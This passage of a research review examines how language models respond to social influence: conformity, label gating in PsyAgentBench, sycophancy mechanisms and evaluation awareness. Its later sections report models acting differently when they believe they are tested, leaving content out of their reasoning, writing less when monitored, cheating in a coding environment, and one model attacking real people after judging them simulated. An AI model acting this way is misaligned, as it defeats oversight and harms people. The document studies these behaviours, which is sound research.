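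The groups also developed preferences that weren't apparent in a single agent's first choice. When the only options were Q and M, no model showed a statistically significant preference before it had any history. Yet all 40 Llama 3 groups, all 40 Llama 3.1 groups and 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups settled on M. Claude groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. This is weak evidence of a preference, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

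Llama 3.1's choices show how such a preference can develop. After a match, an agent almost always kept the same name, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. Choices remained balanced over the first two interactions. But agents that had failed twice, first choosing M when their partner chose Q and then Q when their partner chose M, chose M next 85% of the time. Agents that had failed with Q first and then M chose Q next only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, 56% of all choices were M, which made M more likely to succeed and further increased its use.

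A model can therefore appear neutral when tested without any history and still be biased when given certain histories. An experimenter could find this bias by giving the model matched histories with the labels exchanged, without running a whole population.

### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups with everyone using the same name and added agents who always used the other one. The table gives the number needed to overturn each convention:

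| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The requirement ranges from none, for Llama 3.1, which abandoned Q without any outside pressure, to 67% of the group, which is a majority. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25%, but the results for models don't support a single threshold. Comparisons between models are rough, because the Llama 3 groups were larger, their agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and each condition had only three runs.

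### Larger groups and longer exchanges

The same researchers and a colleague later studied the effect of population size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary by NERDS (2026), the research group of one of them, interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one among neutral agents, or reverse it so that the group settled on the name its members disfavoured.

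The winning name was more predictable in larger populations for every model and pair of names. A few chance matches can decide which name wins in a small group, but they tend to cancel out in a large one. The population size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. In a test with a few dozen agents, either name could therefore win even when a much larger population would almost always choose the same one.

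Agents in practical use usually exchange explanations as well as votes. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages about mathematics questions and political statements. Discussion made the groups more accurate on the mathematics questions and often moved them to the right on the political statements.

Zou's model is also based on statistical physics, but agents can attract or repel one another, and some have more influence than others. Agents with the correct answer had the most influence. The basic majority-force formula can't represent unequal influence because it counts every vote equally. Given only the agents' initial opinions, Zou's model predicted changes in individual opinions better than the standard alternatives did. It also worked for communities with new patterns of connections, which is a harder test than predicting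 a group's behavior from its members' replies to the same kind of list.

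## Recognition, wording and refusal as alternative explanations

Because models' training text describes Asch's line task, a model that follows a wrong majority in a version of it may not be responding to the group. It may instead be reproducing a result it remembers, acting out a part, or doing what it takes the prompt to be asking for. The answers alone can't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter has to add conditions:

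| Alternative explanation | What the model does | Condition that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Reproduces results it read about in training | The same task with invented content |
| Obedience to a label | Produces the behaviour that the experiment's name suggests | The same task with no name, or with another experiment's name |
| Role-play | Acts out a character described in the prompt | The same task without the character |
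| Sensitivity to wording | Reacts to an incidental feature of one prompt | Several paraphrases of both treatment and control |
| Selective refusal | Declines to answer more often in one condition than in another | A separate count of refusals in each condition |

Recall depends on contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Contamination normally raises exam scores. Bose cites research in which models' accuracy fell by an average of 57% when the researchers rewrote the answer options so that memorised text no longer helped. The effect of contamination on a psychology experiment is harder to predict. A model that recognises Asch's task could conform, as many of the students did, or resist, because it was also trained on text explaining that the majority is wrong.

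### Naming the experiment

Bose built PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments for language models, to test several of these explanations together. Each experiment varies three things. The system prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task (the "blind" version). The content is either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. The prompt gives the model no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others").

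That makes 12 combinations per experiment, each with 20 runs of 8 to 12 items. The released data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments. Two of these didn't transfer properly to language models, so the main results cover the other five.

In the invented version of Asch's task, the model matches strings of made-up symbols instead of line lengths. The table gives the conformity rate, in percent, without a persona. Each figure comes from about 120 critical trials:

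| Model | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |

gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, conformed only when the prompt named the experiment, a pattern called label gating. In one reply, the model noted that the correct line was 15 units long but still followed the group, so it hadn't simply misread the lines. Naming the experiment had almost no effect on the two Llama models, so label gating isn't a general property of language models.

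The experiment's name also contains a strong hint. The prompt describes the model as a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and the word "conformity" could act as an instruction. Bose acknowledges this possibility but hasn't run the most helpful test, which is to give the task a wrong name, such as calling the line task a study of anchoring. If gpt-oss-120B still conformed, announcing any psychology experiment would be enough to produce conformity. If it stopped, the content of the name would matter, and a further version could refer to "Asch's 1955 study" without the word "conformity". That would identify the experiment to a model that can recognize it without giving a hint to one that can't.

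### Textbook and invented content

Llama 3.3 70B did conform when the prompt both named the experiment and gave the model the agreeable persona. Its conformity rate was 46.2% with the textbook lines and 3.8% with the invented symbols, as one would expect if the model was recalling the original study. In the same conditions, the rate for gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. Bose takes this as a sign of a more general mechanism in that model.

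The contrast is smaller than it looks, because 96.7% is close to the maximum. The invented content reduced gpt-oss-120B's odds of conforming by a factor of about 5. Without a persona, its rate fell from 83.3% to 39.2%, which reduced the odds by a factor of about 8. Llama 3.3 70B's odds fell by a factor of about 22. So gpt-oss-120B also conformed considerably more with familiar content, though its conformity depended less on familiarity than Llama's did.

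The Llama models had error rates of up to 10% on the symbol task when they worked alone, while gpt-oss-120B made almost no errors, so the two versions of the task were not equally difficult for every model. This probably doesn't explain Llama's fall in conformity, since models usually conform more when a task is harder. But the experiment used only one kind of invented task, and another might have given a different result.

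The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models. This is weak evidence about personality, because telling a model that it is comfortable disagreeing with others comes close to telling it to disagree. Bose therefore treats the persona results as effects of two particular sentences, and plans to replace those sentences with descriptions of behaviour that don't overlap with the outcomes.

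### Anchoring, framing and sunk cost

Bose ran the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B, so the differences in results between tasks may not hold for other models.

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number just seen, even an irrelevant one. The anchoring index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimate changes by as much as the number does. For people it is about 0.49. The model's median index was exactly 0 in every condition for general-knowledge quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, and naming the experiment made little difference.

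An anchoring index near 1 need not indicate an extreme bias, because the model had nothing to go on except the figure it was given. A question about the price of an imaginary commodity offers no other clue. People also anchor when they partly know the answer. Testing whether the model does too would require quantities that it knows only roughly.

The framing experiment offers a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, described as either gains or losses. In the textbook version, the outcomes are lives saved or lost in a disease outbreak. The framing effect is

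P(sure option | gains) − P(sure option | losses)

and in people it is about 0.50. In the blind textbook version, the model chose the sure option nearly every time under both descriptions, for an effect of 0.02. When the prompt named the experiment, it chose the sure option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, for an effect of 0.62. With invented content, fictional logistics failures in place of the outbreak, the effect was larger still, at 0.79.

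A model that was only recalling the textbook figure should have shown a larger effect on the textbook problem. The model could still have learned the general pattern that subjects play safe with gains and gamble with losses, and applied it to new material. The blind result is also less informative than it seems, because a model that strongly prefers the sure option may be slightly sensitive to framing without ever changing its choice. A problem on which the model normally splits its choices would be a better test.

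The disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect in the named versions, to −0.32 with the textbook problem and −0.46 with the invented one. In the blind versions, it lowered the share of choices for the sure option from nearly 100% to about 50% under both descriptions. The persona thus changed the model's attitude to the gamble itself, which the framing effect alone would not show.

The last of the three experiments concerns sunk cost, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. The human effect is about 35 percentage points. The model's was zero in nine of the 12 combinations and at most 2 points in the other three, with or without the experiment's name. However, the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. A model that acts on this information will abandon the project regardless of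 past spending, so the experiment can't detect a weaker tendency. Past spending would have more chance to affect the decision if the project's prospects were evenly balanced.

### Refusals and other failures of transfer

The remaining experiment used the minimal-group paradigm, in which people divide points between members of their own group and another group. Even if the groups are arbitrary, people tend to favour their own. The textbook version forms groups by preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the invented version uses nonsense names and a coin flip. In many trials, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points at all. The table gives its refusal rate in percent, based on 160 trials per condition:

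| Content and label | Agreeable persona | No persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, blind | 0.0 | 14.4 | 3.1 |
| Textbook, named | 2.5 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Invented, blind | 1.9 | 19.4 | 4.4 |
| Invented, named | 3.8 | 10.0 | 3.8 |

Each persona made refusal much less common, which is surprising because the two describe opposite characters. Having any identity may be enough to make the task look like fiction. A persona with a name but no traits would test this, as Bose suggests.

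Naming the experiment raised refusals for the painting groups and lowered them for the coin-flip groups. These opposite effects are tentative, because each change is only a little over two standard errors even if the trials are independent. Perhaps the name led the model to treat the invented groups as part of a harmless exercise.

When the prompt named the experiment and the model did divide the points, it favoured its own group by 8% to 25% of the total, compared with about 35% for people. But the refusals make these figures hard to interpret. Suppose the model refuses in 23.8% of trials and favours its own group by 22% in the rest. If it would have divided the points evenly in the trials it refused, the average over all trials would be 17%. If it would have given everything to its own group, the average would be 41%, more than twice as high. The refusal rate also differs between the conditions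 that the experiment compares. Bose calls this problem safety selection.

The scoring software at first counted refusals as badly formatted answers, because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. Studies that discard unreadable answers could be missing refusals in the same way.

Two other experiments failed for different reasons. In one on reciprocity, a scripted peer made a burdensome request, in some cases after doing the model an unrequested favour. With the agreeable persona the model always complied, and with the disagreeable one it almost never did, whether or not the peer had done the favour. Bose calls this persona dominance, meaning that the persona determined the outcome too strongly for the favour to change it. The measured effect of the favour was zero, but this is no evidence that favours don't affect the model. Without a persona, the favour seemed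 to raise compliance in one condition and lower it in another.

The other failed experiment tested false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. The model stated a preference and estimated how many others would agree, and its estimate was compared with the preferences of further samples of the same model. Suppose 95 of 100 samples prefer tea to coffee and each guesses that 70% of people do. That guess may be reasonable for people, but it would count as a 25-point underestimate. In the actual experiment, the model underestimated agreement in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 points, the reverse of the human result.

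Bose calls this population collapse, because many samples from one model don't form a varied population. Comparing the estimates with a survey of people would solve the problem, which doesn't arise in experiments that compare each answer with a known correct one.

Bose had planned to score each experiment on how well it reproduced the human result, but dropped the idea because a single score hid these differences. An average over the five experiments would combine an effect that appeared only when the experiment was named, one that appeared only when the quantity was unfamiliar, and one that refusals partly hid.

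### Conformity when nobody names Asch

Bose suggests that some of the conformity in earlier studies may come from models complying with the experiment's name in the prompt. This can't explain conformity when the prompt didn't name an experiment, as in Soffer and colleagues' tests with unlabelled peers, which still produced some conformity.

Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference from the near-zero blind rates in PsyAgentBench. Comparing two stated lengths is trivial for most models. In the experiments described earlier, models conformed more on difficult tasks and ignored groups that chose an absurd word. The blind rates therefore don't show that the same models would resist a majority on a hard question.

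However, difficulty can't explain why gpt-oss-120B went from 0% to 83.3% on the same lines. Naming the experiment in the prompt apparently led the model to give wrong answers to questions it could otherwise get right. So following a group on hard questions and acting out a named experiment may be separate behaviours.

A single experiment could separate the effects of difficulty and the label by varying both. The easy version would state the lengths of the lines, and harder versions would require progressively longer calculations to find them. Blind conformity should rise with the length of the calculation if difficulty is the main cause, but stay near zero in every version if the label is.

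A model may also recognise the Asch experiment when the prompt doesn't name it, since three lines and five people who agree on a wrong one are hard to mistake for anything else. In the blind version, a model might recognise a test of independence and resist the majority to pass it. The invented symbols make this less likely, and blind conformity was near zero with those too. But five peers giving the same plainly wrong answer is odd in any task, so a capable model may still suspect a test.

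### Wording as a source of uncertainty

Many features of a prompt besides an experiment's name can change a result. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models on changes in survey wording that are known to influence people, and on other changes that should make no difference. A model that behaves like a person would ideally respond only to the first kind, but most of the models didn't show this pattern.

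People who are confident of their opinions are less affected by how a question is phrased. In seven of the nine models, though, uncertainty was unrelated to how much the phrasing shifted their answers. Uncertain answers are therefore not always the easiest to change, although they usually were in the conformity and sycophancy experiments described earlier.

Adding detail to a prompt doesn't reliably remove bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested eight biases in 45 models with prompts that ranged from brief to detailed. More detail improved resistance to availability bias (judging events by how easily examples come to mind) by up to 14.9%, but reduced resistance to overattribution by up to 8.8%. A researcher who used only the detailed prompts would reach different conclusions about which biases matter most.

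Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much uncertainty in bias scores comes from prompt wording. According to Bose, the study tested eleven biases in eight models with paired control and treatment prompts. It divided the uncertainty in each score into a statistical part, due to the limited number of trials, and a systematic part, due to the wording. The systematic part was larger for most biases. Many sizeable effects were significant in an analysis of the individual trials but failed a cautious test that compared the different wordings.

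The two kinds of analysis can disagree because more trials reduce only one part of the uncertainty. Roughly,

variance of the average effect = (variance between wordings) / V + (sampling variance) / (V × R)

where V is the number of wordings and R the number of trials with each. Suppose a researcher writes five pairs of prompts and runs every prompt 200 times. The influence effects for the five pairs are −6, 2, 8, 14 and 22 percentage points, with an average of 8. If the pushed answer appears about half the time, the sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from about 4 to 12 points, so the effect looks well established. An interval based on the spread between the five pairs runs from about −5 to 21.

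The first interval suits a claim about those five pairs, and the second suits a claim about similar prompts in general. Running each prompt more times would barely change the second interval, as with repeated samples of one question, but writing more prompts would narrow both.

The same caution applies to PsyAgentBench. Bose gives a 95% interval of 75.6% to 88.9% for gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate of 83.3%. The interval covers sampling error but not the choice of scenario or the wording of the label. The gap between 0% and 83.3% is too large to be sampling noise, but announcing the experiment differently could change its size considerably.

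### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model can be highly aware and still behave consistently. Naming an experiment is an extreme way to trigger evaluation awareness, because the model no longer has to work out that it is in a test.

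Current models often work out for themselves that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests of models before their release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of episodes in one of these tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

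Other measures give lower figures. cheema discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. This criterion is stricter than considering the possibility of a test. cheema points out that Anthropic didn't report which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour or by how much.

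Newer models don't always mention being tested more often than older ones. Forkast, a news outlet, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5.

Awareness of being tested matters to an influence experiment if it changes the model's answers, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites work by Nayan and others, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. By contrast, Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models secretly behaved harmfully more often when evaluation awareness was removed and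 less often when it was added.

### Right and wrong objectives

The closest thing to the missing wrong-name test is an OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). It tested agents that come across warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective raised the rate substantially, while telling it a wrong objective lowered the rate. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* gives figures for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings and 18% when told that it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads).

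The figure may be low because the agent mistook the genuine warnings for planted instructions. Ignoring them would then be a sensible response to false information about the task, rather than an attempt to please the examiner. The same ambiguity affects label gating in the Asch task. A model that learns it is in a conformity experiment may infer that the peers are actors, that the researcher wants it to conform, or that its answers have no consequences.

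If the result carries over to the Asch task, the word "conformity" should matter more than "experiment". But naming the real objective made OpenAI's agents more successful, whereas naming the Asch experiment made gpt-oss-120B give answers it had just identified as wrong. Those wrong answers are easier to explain if the model was supplying the result it associates with the experiment than if it was trying to do well in a test.

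Simply telling some newer models that they are being tested can change their behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison uses one environment and one line. The line also hints at the objective, since a model could guess that a benchmark of behaviour is meant to detect cheating.

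Awareness of an observer may also affect style more than substance. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious, 20 for each of five descriptions of who was watching. The agents' vocabulary became about 25% more varied over a debate when people were monitoring it, 22% when an automated system was, and 18% when the agents had an audience that wasn't monitoring them. Messages were longest with the audience. They conclude that the observer's identity matters, but they used only one wording for each description, so the differences could have come from the wording instead. They also didn't measure whether any agent changed its position.

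### Looking for recognition in a model's reasoning

Researchers can check for recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this is the Asch experiment". Such a remark shows that the model associated the task with the study, but not that the association changed its answer. The absence of such remarks is becoming weaker evidence that the model didn't recognise the task.

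A model could easily recognise a famous experiment without mentioning it in its written reasoning, based on two AISI results reported by 凤凰网. In the first, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the previous limit was about 6 minutes. Recognising a famous experiment takes much less thought than solving such a problem. In the second, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The results don't show how often models leave out that they recognise an experiment when nobody has told them to. In separate tests, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

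Comparing named, blind and wrongly named versions of a task avoids this difficulty, because it relies on the model's answers rather than its comments on them. Even if an effect depends on recognition, the behaviour can still matter. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks on real people by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation, since it may conclude the same when the situation is real.

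## What a human-like result says about the model

A model might follow a wrong majority even when the prompt doesn't name Asch, the material is new and several wordings give the same result. It is then tempting to say that the model conforms as people do. The argument usually runs like this:

1. A controlled social cue changes the model's behaviour.
2. The same cue changes human behaviour in the same direction.
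3. Like effects have like causes.
4. Therefore the model has the human tendency.

An experiment with a matched control can establish the first premise, and a comparison with people can establish the second. The third is a general principle about causes, which neither kind of experiment supports.

### A program that conforms

A short program could take the student's role in Asch's experiment using three error rates copied from a psychology paper. It would name the group's wrong line on 32% of critical trials if the group is unanimous, and on 5.5% if one member gives the right answer. Without a group, it would name a wrong line 1% of the time. Its influence effect would be 32 − 1 = 31 percentage points, about the same as the students', and an ally would reduce its errors just as much. Yet the program would never compare the lines, treat the others' answers as evidence or face their disapproval.

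A program could match the average conformity rate in Asch's experiments by giving each simulated student an independent 32% chance of conforming on each critical trial. But about 99% of the simulated students would then conform at least once in 12 trials (1 − 0.68¹²), compared with only about three quarters of Asch's students. The programmer could match that figure too by giving each simulated student a different rate. A better test is a condition that the programmer didn't plan for, such as a prize for accuracy.

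*Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) calls inferring shared mechanisms from similar results the "alignment as explanation" fallacy. A digital clock and a mechanical one show the same time through different mechanisms. Lin accepts that language models do more than look up stored replies. But their training text includes Asch's percentages, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than reproducing a human result nobody has published.

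The conclusion is also vague about "the human tendency". Some of the students who conformed in Asch's experiments may have doubted their eyes, and others may have wanted to avoid standing out. Even a model whose answers matched people's perfectly could share only one of these causes.

### Four possible causes

Similar effects are still some evidence of similar causes. How much depends on how easily other causes could produce them, and there are at least four candidates for language models:

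| Possible cause | What it predicts | An experiment to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Regularities learned from human text | The effect exists before preference training and follows what people write about influence, even where they behave differently | Pretrain copies of a model with and without passages about people giving in to others |
| Preference training that rewards agreement | The effect grows during this training, especially for claims by the user | Give two copies of one pretrained model the same training, but reward agreement in only one |
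| Sound inference from others' answers | The effect grows with the others' accuracy and independence, and shrinks as the model's own confidence rises | Keep the printed answers the same, but say that the peers worked separately or copied one another |
| Copying of repeated tokens | The effect grows with the number of copies and disappears if the cue shares no words with the answer | Describe the answer in other words, or repeat it without a speaker |

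Pretraining may give a model a slight tendency to agree, which preference training can then strengthen if agreeable answers tend to earn more reward. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises evidence that human raters sometimes prefer sycophantic answers to correct ones.

A common form of preference training aims for new probabilities given by

p′(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / b)

Here p(y) is the original probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and b controls how close the model stays to its original behaviour. Suppose a pretrained model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, agreement receives one extra unit of reward, and b = 0.5. Preference training multiplies the odds of agreement by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises the rate from 20% to about 65%. Both pretraining and preference training therefore contribute to the result.

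*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites findings that some kinds of sycophancy increase with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed more often with claims framed as "I believe" than as "They believe", as one would expect if training rewarded agreement with the user in particular. But rewarded agreement can't explain all the results, because instruction tuning reduced conformity to invented participants in four small models.

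### Testing for copying

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates copying from the other causes. The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions that the models answered correctly on their own. In the basic version, the user named a wrong answer by its letter. In another, the user described it without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The models gave in more often to the descriptions than to the letters, so they can't just have been repeating a word from the prompt.

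The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that carried the opinion. They concentrated on attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. They ran a model with and without the opinion, copied one head's output from the run without it into the run with it, and checked whether the correct answer returned. This technique is called patching. Their measure was

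recovery = (d_patched − d_opinion) / (d_plain − d_opinion)

where d is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer. If d is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the head accounts for about half of the change.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching four heads together reduced agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%. The researchers had chosen only questions on which the model gave in to the user. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same for letters and descriptions. None of the ten met the usual criteria for an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Copying may still matter when a prompt repeats a wrong answer many times, as conformity prompts do, but this experiment had only one speaker.

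When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most important heads were the same as before, and several of the new ones strongly encoded the correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer. Giving in to "I believe the answer is B" and giving in to "Are you sure?" look similar from the outside, and researchers call both sycophancy. If similar behavior can have different causes within one small network, then similar behavior in a person and a model is weak evidence of a shared cause.

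### Testing for inference

The evidence for inference is mixed. Shapira and colleagues found that disabling 1,000 weights reduced both sycophancy and the acceptance of good corrections. They also searched for the 1,000 weights that mattered most when a model followed a reliable source, using no examples of sycophancy. About a third of these were in the original set, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. This suggests that sycophancy and following a reliable source depend on some of the same weights, but not all. Disabling the original set barely affected the models' ability to learn invented labels from examples in the prompt, so it did not cause a general loss of the ability to use context.

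A shared mechanism for taking in claims does not necessarily weigh them soundly. A claim's position in the prompt has no bearing on whether it is true. Yet in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end made all five models defer more, by up to 9.9 points. Inference about what is true can explain why models follow reliable sources more often, but not why they defer more when the claim comes last.

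### Does authority erase the right answer?

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, studied how a speaker's expertise affects the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. After each medical exam question, the prompt said that a person at one of four levels, from first-year student to board-certified physician, thought a certain wrong answer was right. The more senior the person, the more often the models went wrong. With the physician's hint, accuracy was 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma, against a baseline of roughly 60%. (The researchers also say that they scored only questions the models got right alone, which would make the baseline 100%, so the size of the fall is unclear.)

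The researchers then trained probes on prompts without hints to read the correct answer from the activations at the last token. When the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy in the late layers fell from above 90% to about 5%. They conclude that authority erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

The probes' 5% accuracy suggests that the hinted answer replaced the correct one at one location, not that the model lost the knowledge in general. With four options, guessing would be right about 25% of the time. To score much lower, the probes must have been detecting the hinted answer where the correct one usually is, which is unsurprising just before the model gives the hinted answer. The correct answer could still be present at other tokens, or in a form that wasn't in the probes' training data. A probe trained on prompts with hints would be a fairer test.

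Gemma's written reasoning also suggests that the model retains some of the knowledge despite the physician's hint. In a question about a diabetic patient's urine, Gemma worked out the same correct chemistry with and without the hint, but with the hint it then chose an option that contradicted this chemistry.

Joswin and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect without the hint. For each question, they subtracted the activations without the hint from those with it, then added the difference to a run without the hint. This reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because adding the difference recreates the activations with the hint at that point in the network.

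The average difference over all questions changed at most 7% of answers, no better than a random vector. Joswin and colleagues take this to mean there is no general "trust more" signal. But each difference also encodes the letter the physician recommended, and averaging over different letters would largely cancel that part. Averaging separately for hints of A, B, C and D would be more informative.

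*When Truth Is Overridden* reached the opposite conclusion about authority, that models agree with users regardless of their claimed expertise and don't represent it internally. Joswin and colleagues point out that the earlier study put the claim before the question, whereas they put it afterwards. The earlier study also used the user's own claim to expertise, while theirs used a third person's. Either difference could matter, so "authority" may not be a single cause even among small open models.

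### What steering adds

A probe shows that a researcher can read some information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. With steering, the researcher goes further, changing the activations and observing the effect on behaviour. Even successful steering may reveal little about what originally caused the behaviour, as *CogBias* illustrates.

Huang and colleagues looked for directions in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B that corresponded to four families of bias. Their first probes were nearly perfect even at the earliest layer because they had learned to detect a warning against bias that appeared at the start of only one of the two prompts. The researchers then gave both prompts similar guidance, except that one recommended a mental shortcut and the other advised against it. The new probes were 97.8% accurate on average, but they might still have been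 detecting the advice rather than any bias in how the model answered.

Subtracting the learned directions lowered the bias scores by 26% to 32%. As a control, the researchers subtracted 100 random directions of the same length. At the strength they used for this comparison, the learned directions lowered the score by an average of 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three. Directions learned for one family of bias also worked about as well on the others.

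Huang and colleagues argue that the learned directions still have a small, consistent advantage, but these results fit the simpler explanation that almost any large enough disturbance lowers the score. In an early trial, strong steering eliminated the measured bias, but at much lower strengths the models had already stopped answering questions such as what the capital of France is. The bias may therefore have disappeared because the models no longer gave sensible answers.

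None of the four families covers conformity (the "social" one mostly concerns stereotypes), so the study doesn't show that anyone can steer social influence in particular. Chen and colleagues' patching is better evidence about causes because it swaps in the output that the same head produces without an opinion. But even a complete account of a model's mechanism wouldn't establish that the mechanism is human-like without a comparably detailed account of the human one.

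### Parahuman behaviour

In their 2025 pilot, Meincke and colleagues used the word "parahuman" for models that respond to persuasion much as people do without being human. In their 2026 study, they suggest that models learn from human text that people defer to experts and return favours, and that human feedback then rewards polite, cooperative replies. They say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, and they describe models as lacking subjective experience.

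All seven persuasion principles raised compliance in models from three companies, which supports the comparison with people. A theory from research on people that correctly predicts the direction of seven effects is useful, whatever the cause. It is less clear that the cues are the same ones that influence people. In the published example for scarcity, the request is a block of data addressed to a program, and the treatment adds a countdown to a reboot. This is very different from a shopper wanting the last item on the shelf. In the example for authority, the model plays a chemistry student, and either Marie Curie or a stranger approaches with a question. The model may comply more with Curie because that is how such a story would continue.

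One way to test the parahuman reading would be to try an influence tactic that most writers assume works but that experiments on people show doesn't. A model that has mainly learned from descriptions of influence should respond to the tactic anyway, while one that has picked up the human tendency itself should not. The experiments would have to be too recent to appear in the training text.

Another approach defines these tendencies by what a model does. On this functional view, a model conforms if a majority shifts its answers in a certain way, which implies nothing about what, if anything, the model experiences. Huang and colleagues use "cognitive bias" in this sense. This kind of definition is enough for someone who needs to know whether a code-reviewing agent will drop a correct objection when its peers disagree.

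The functional view implies that the program with Asch's percentages also conforms. A defender can accept this and add that its conformity is very narrow, since it has no response to anything outside its table. But causes still matter for predicting what a model will do in new conditions. Removing duplicate documents should help if an agent follows a repeated claim because it copies tokens, but will do little if preference training has taught it to agree with users. Even a developer uninterested in whether models have experiences needs to know which of these is happening.

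### Models as substitutes for people

The cause of a human-like result matters even more to researchers who want to use models in place of human participants. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested an earlier finding that models' moral judgments closely match people's. They made small edits that changed the meaning of 30 short scenarios from published studies. For instance, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". Each of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

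One of the four models, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The table gives each model's correlation with people, and the average size of the change in ratings after rewording:

| | Correlation, original | Correlation, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
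| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
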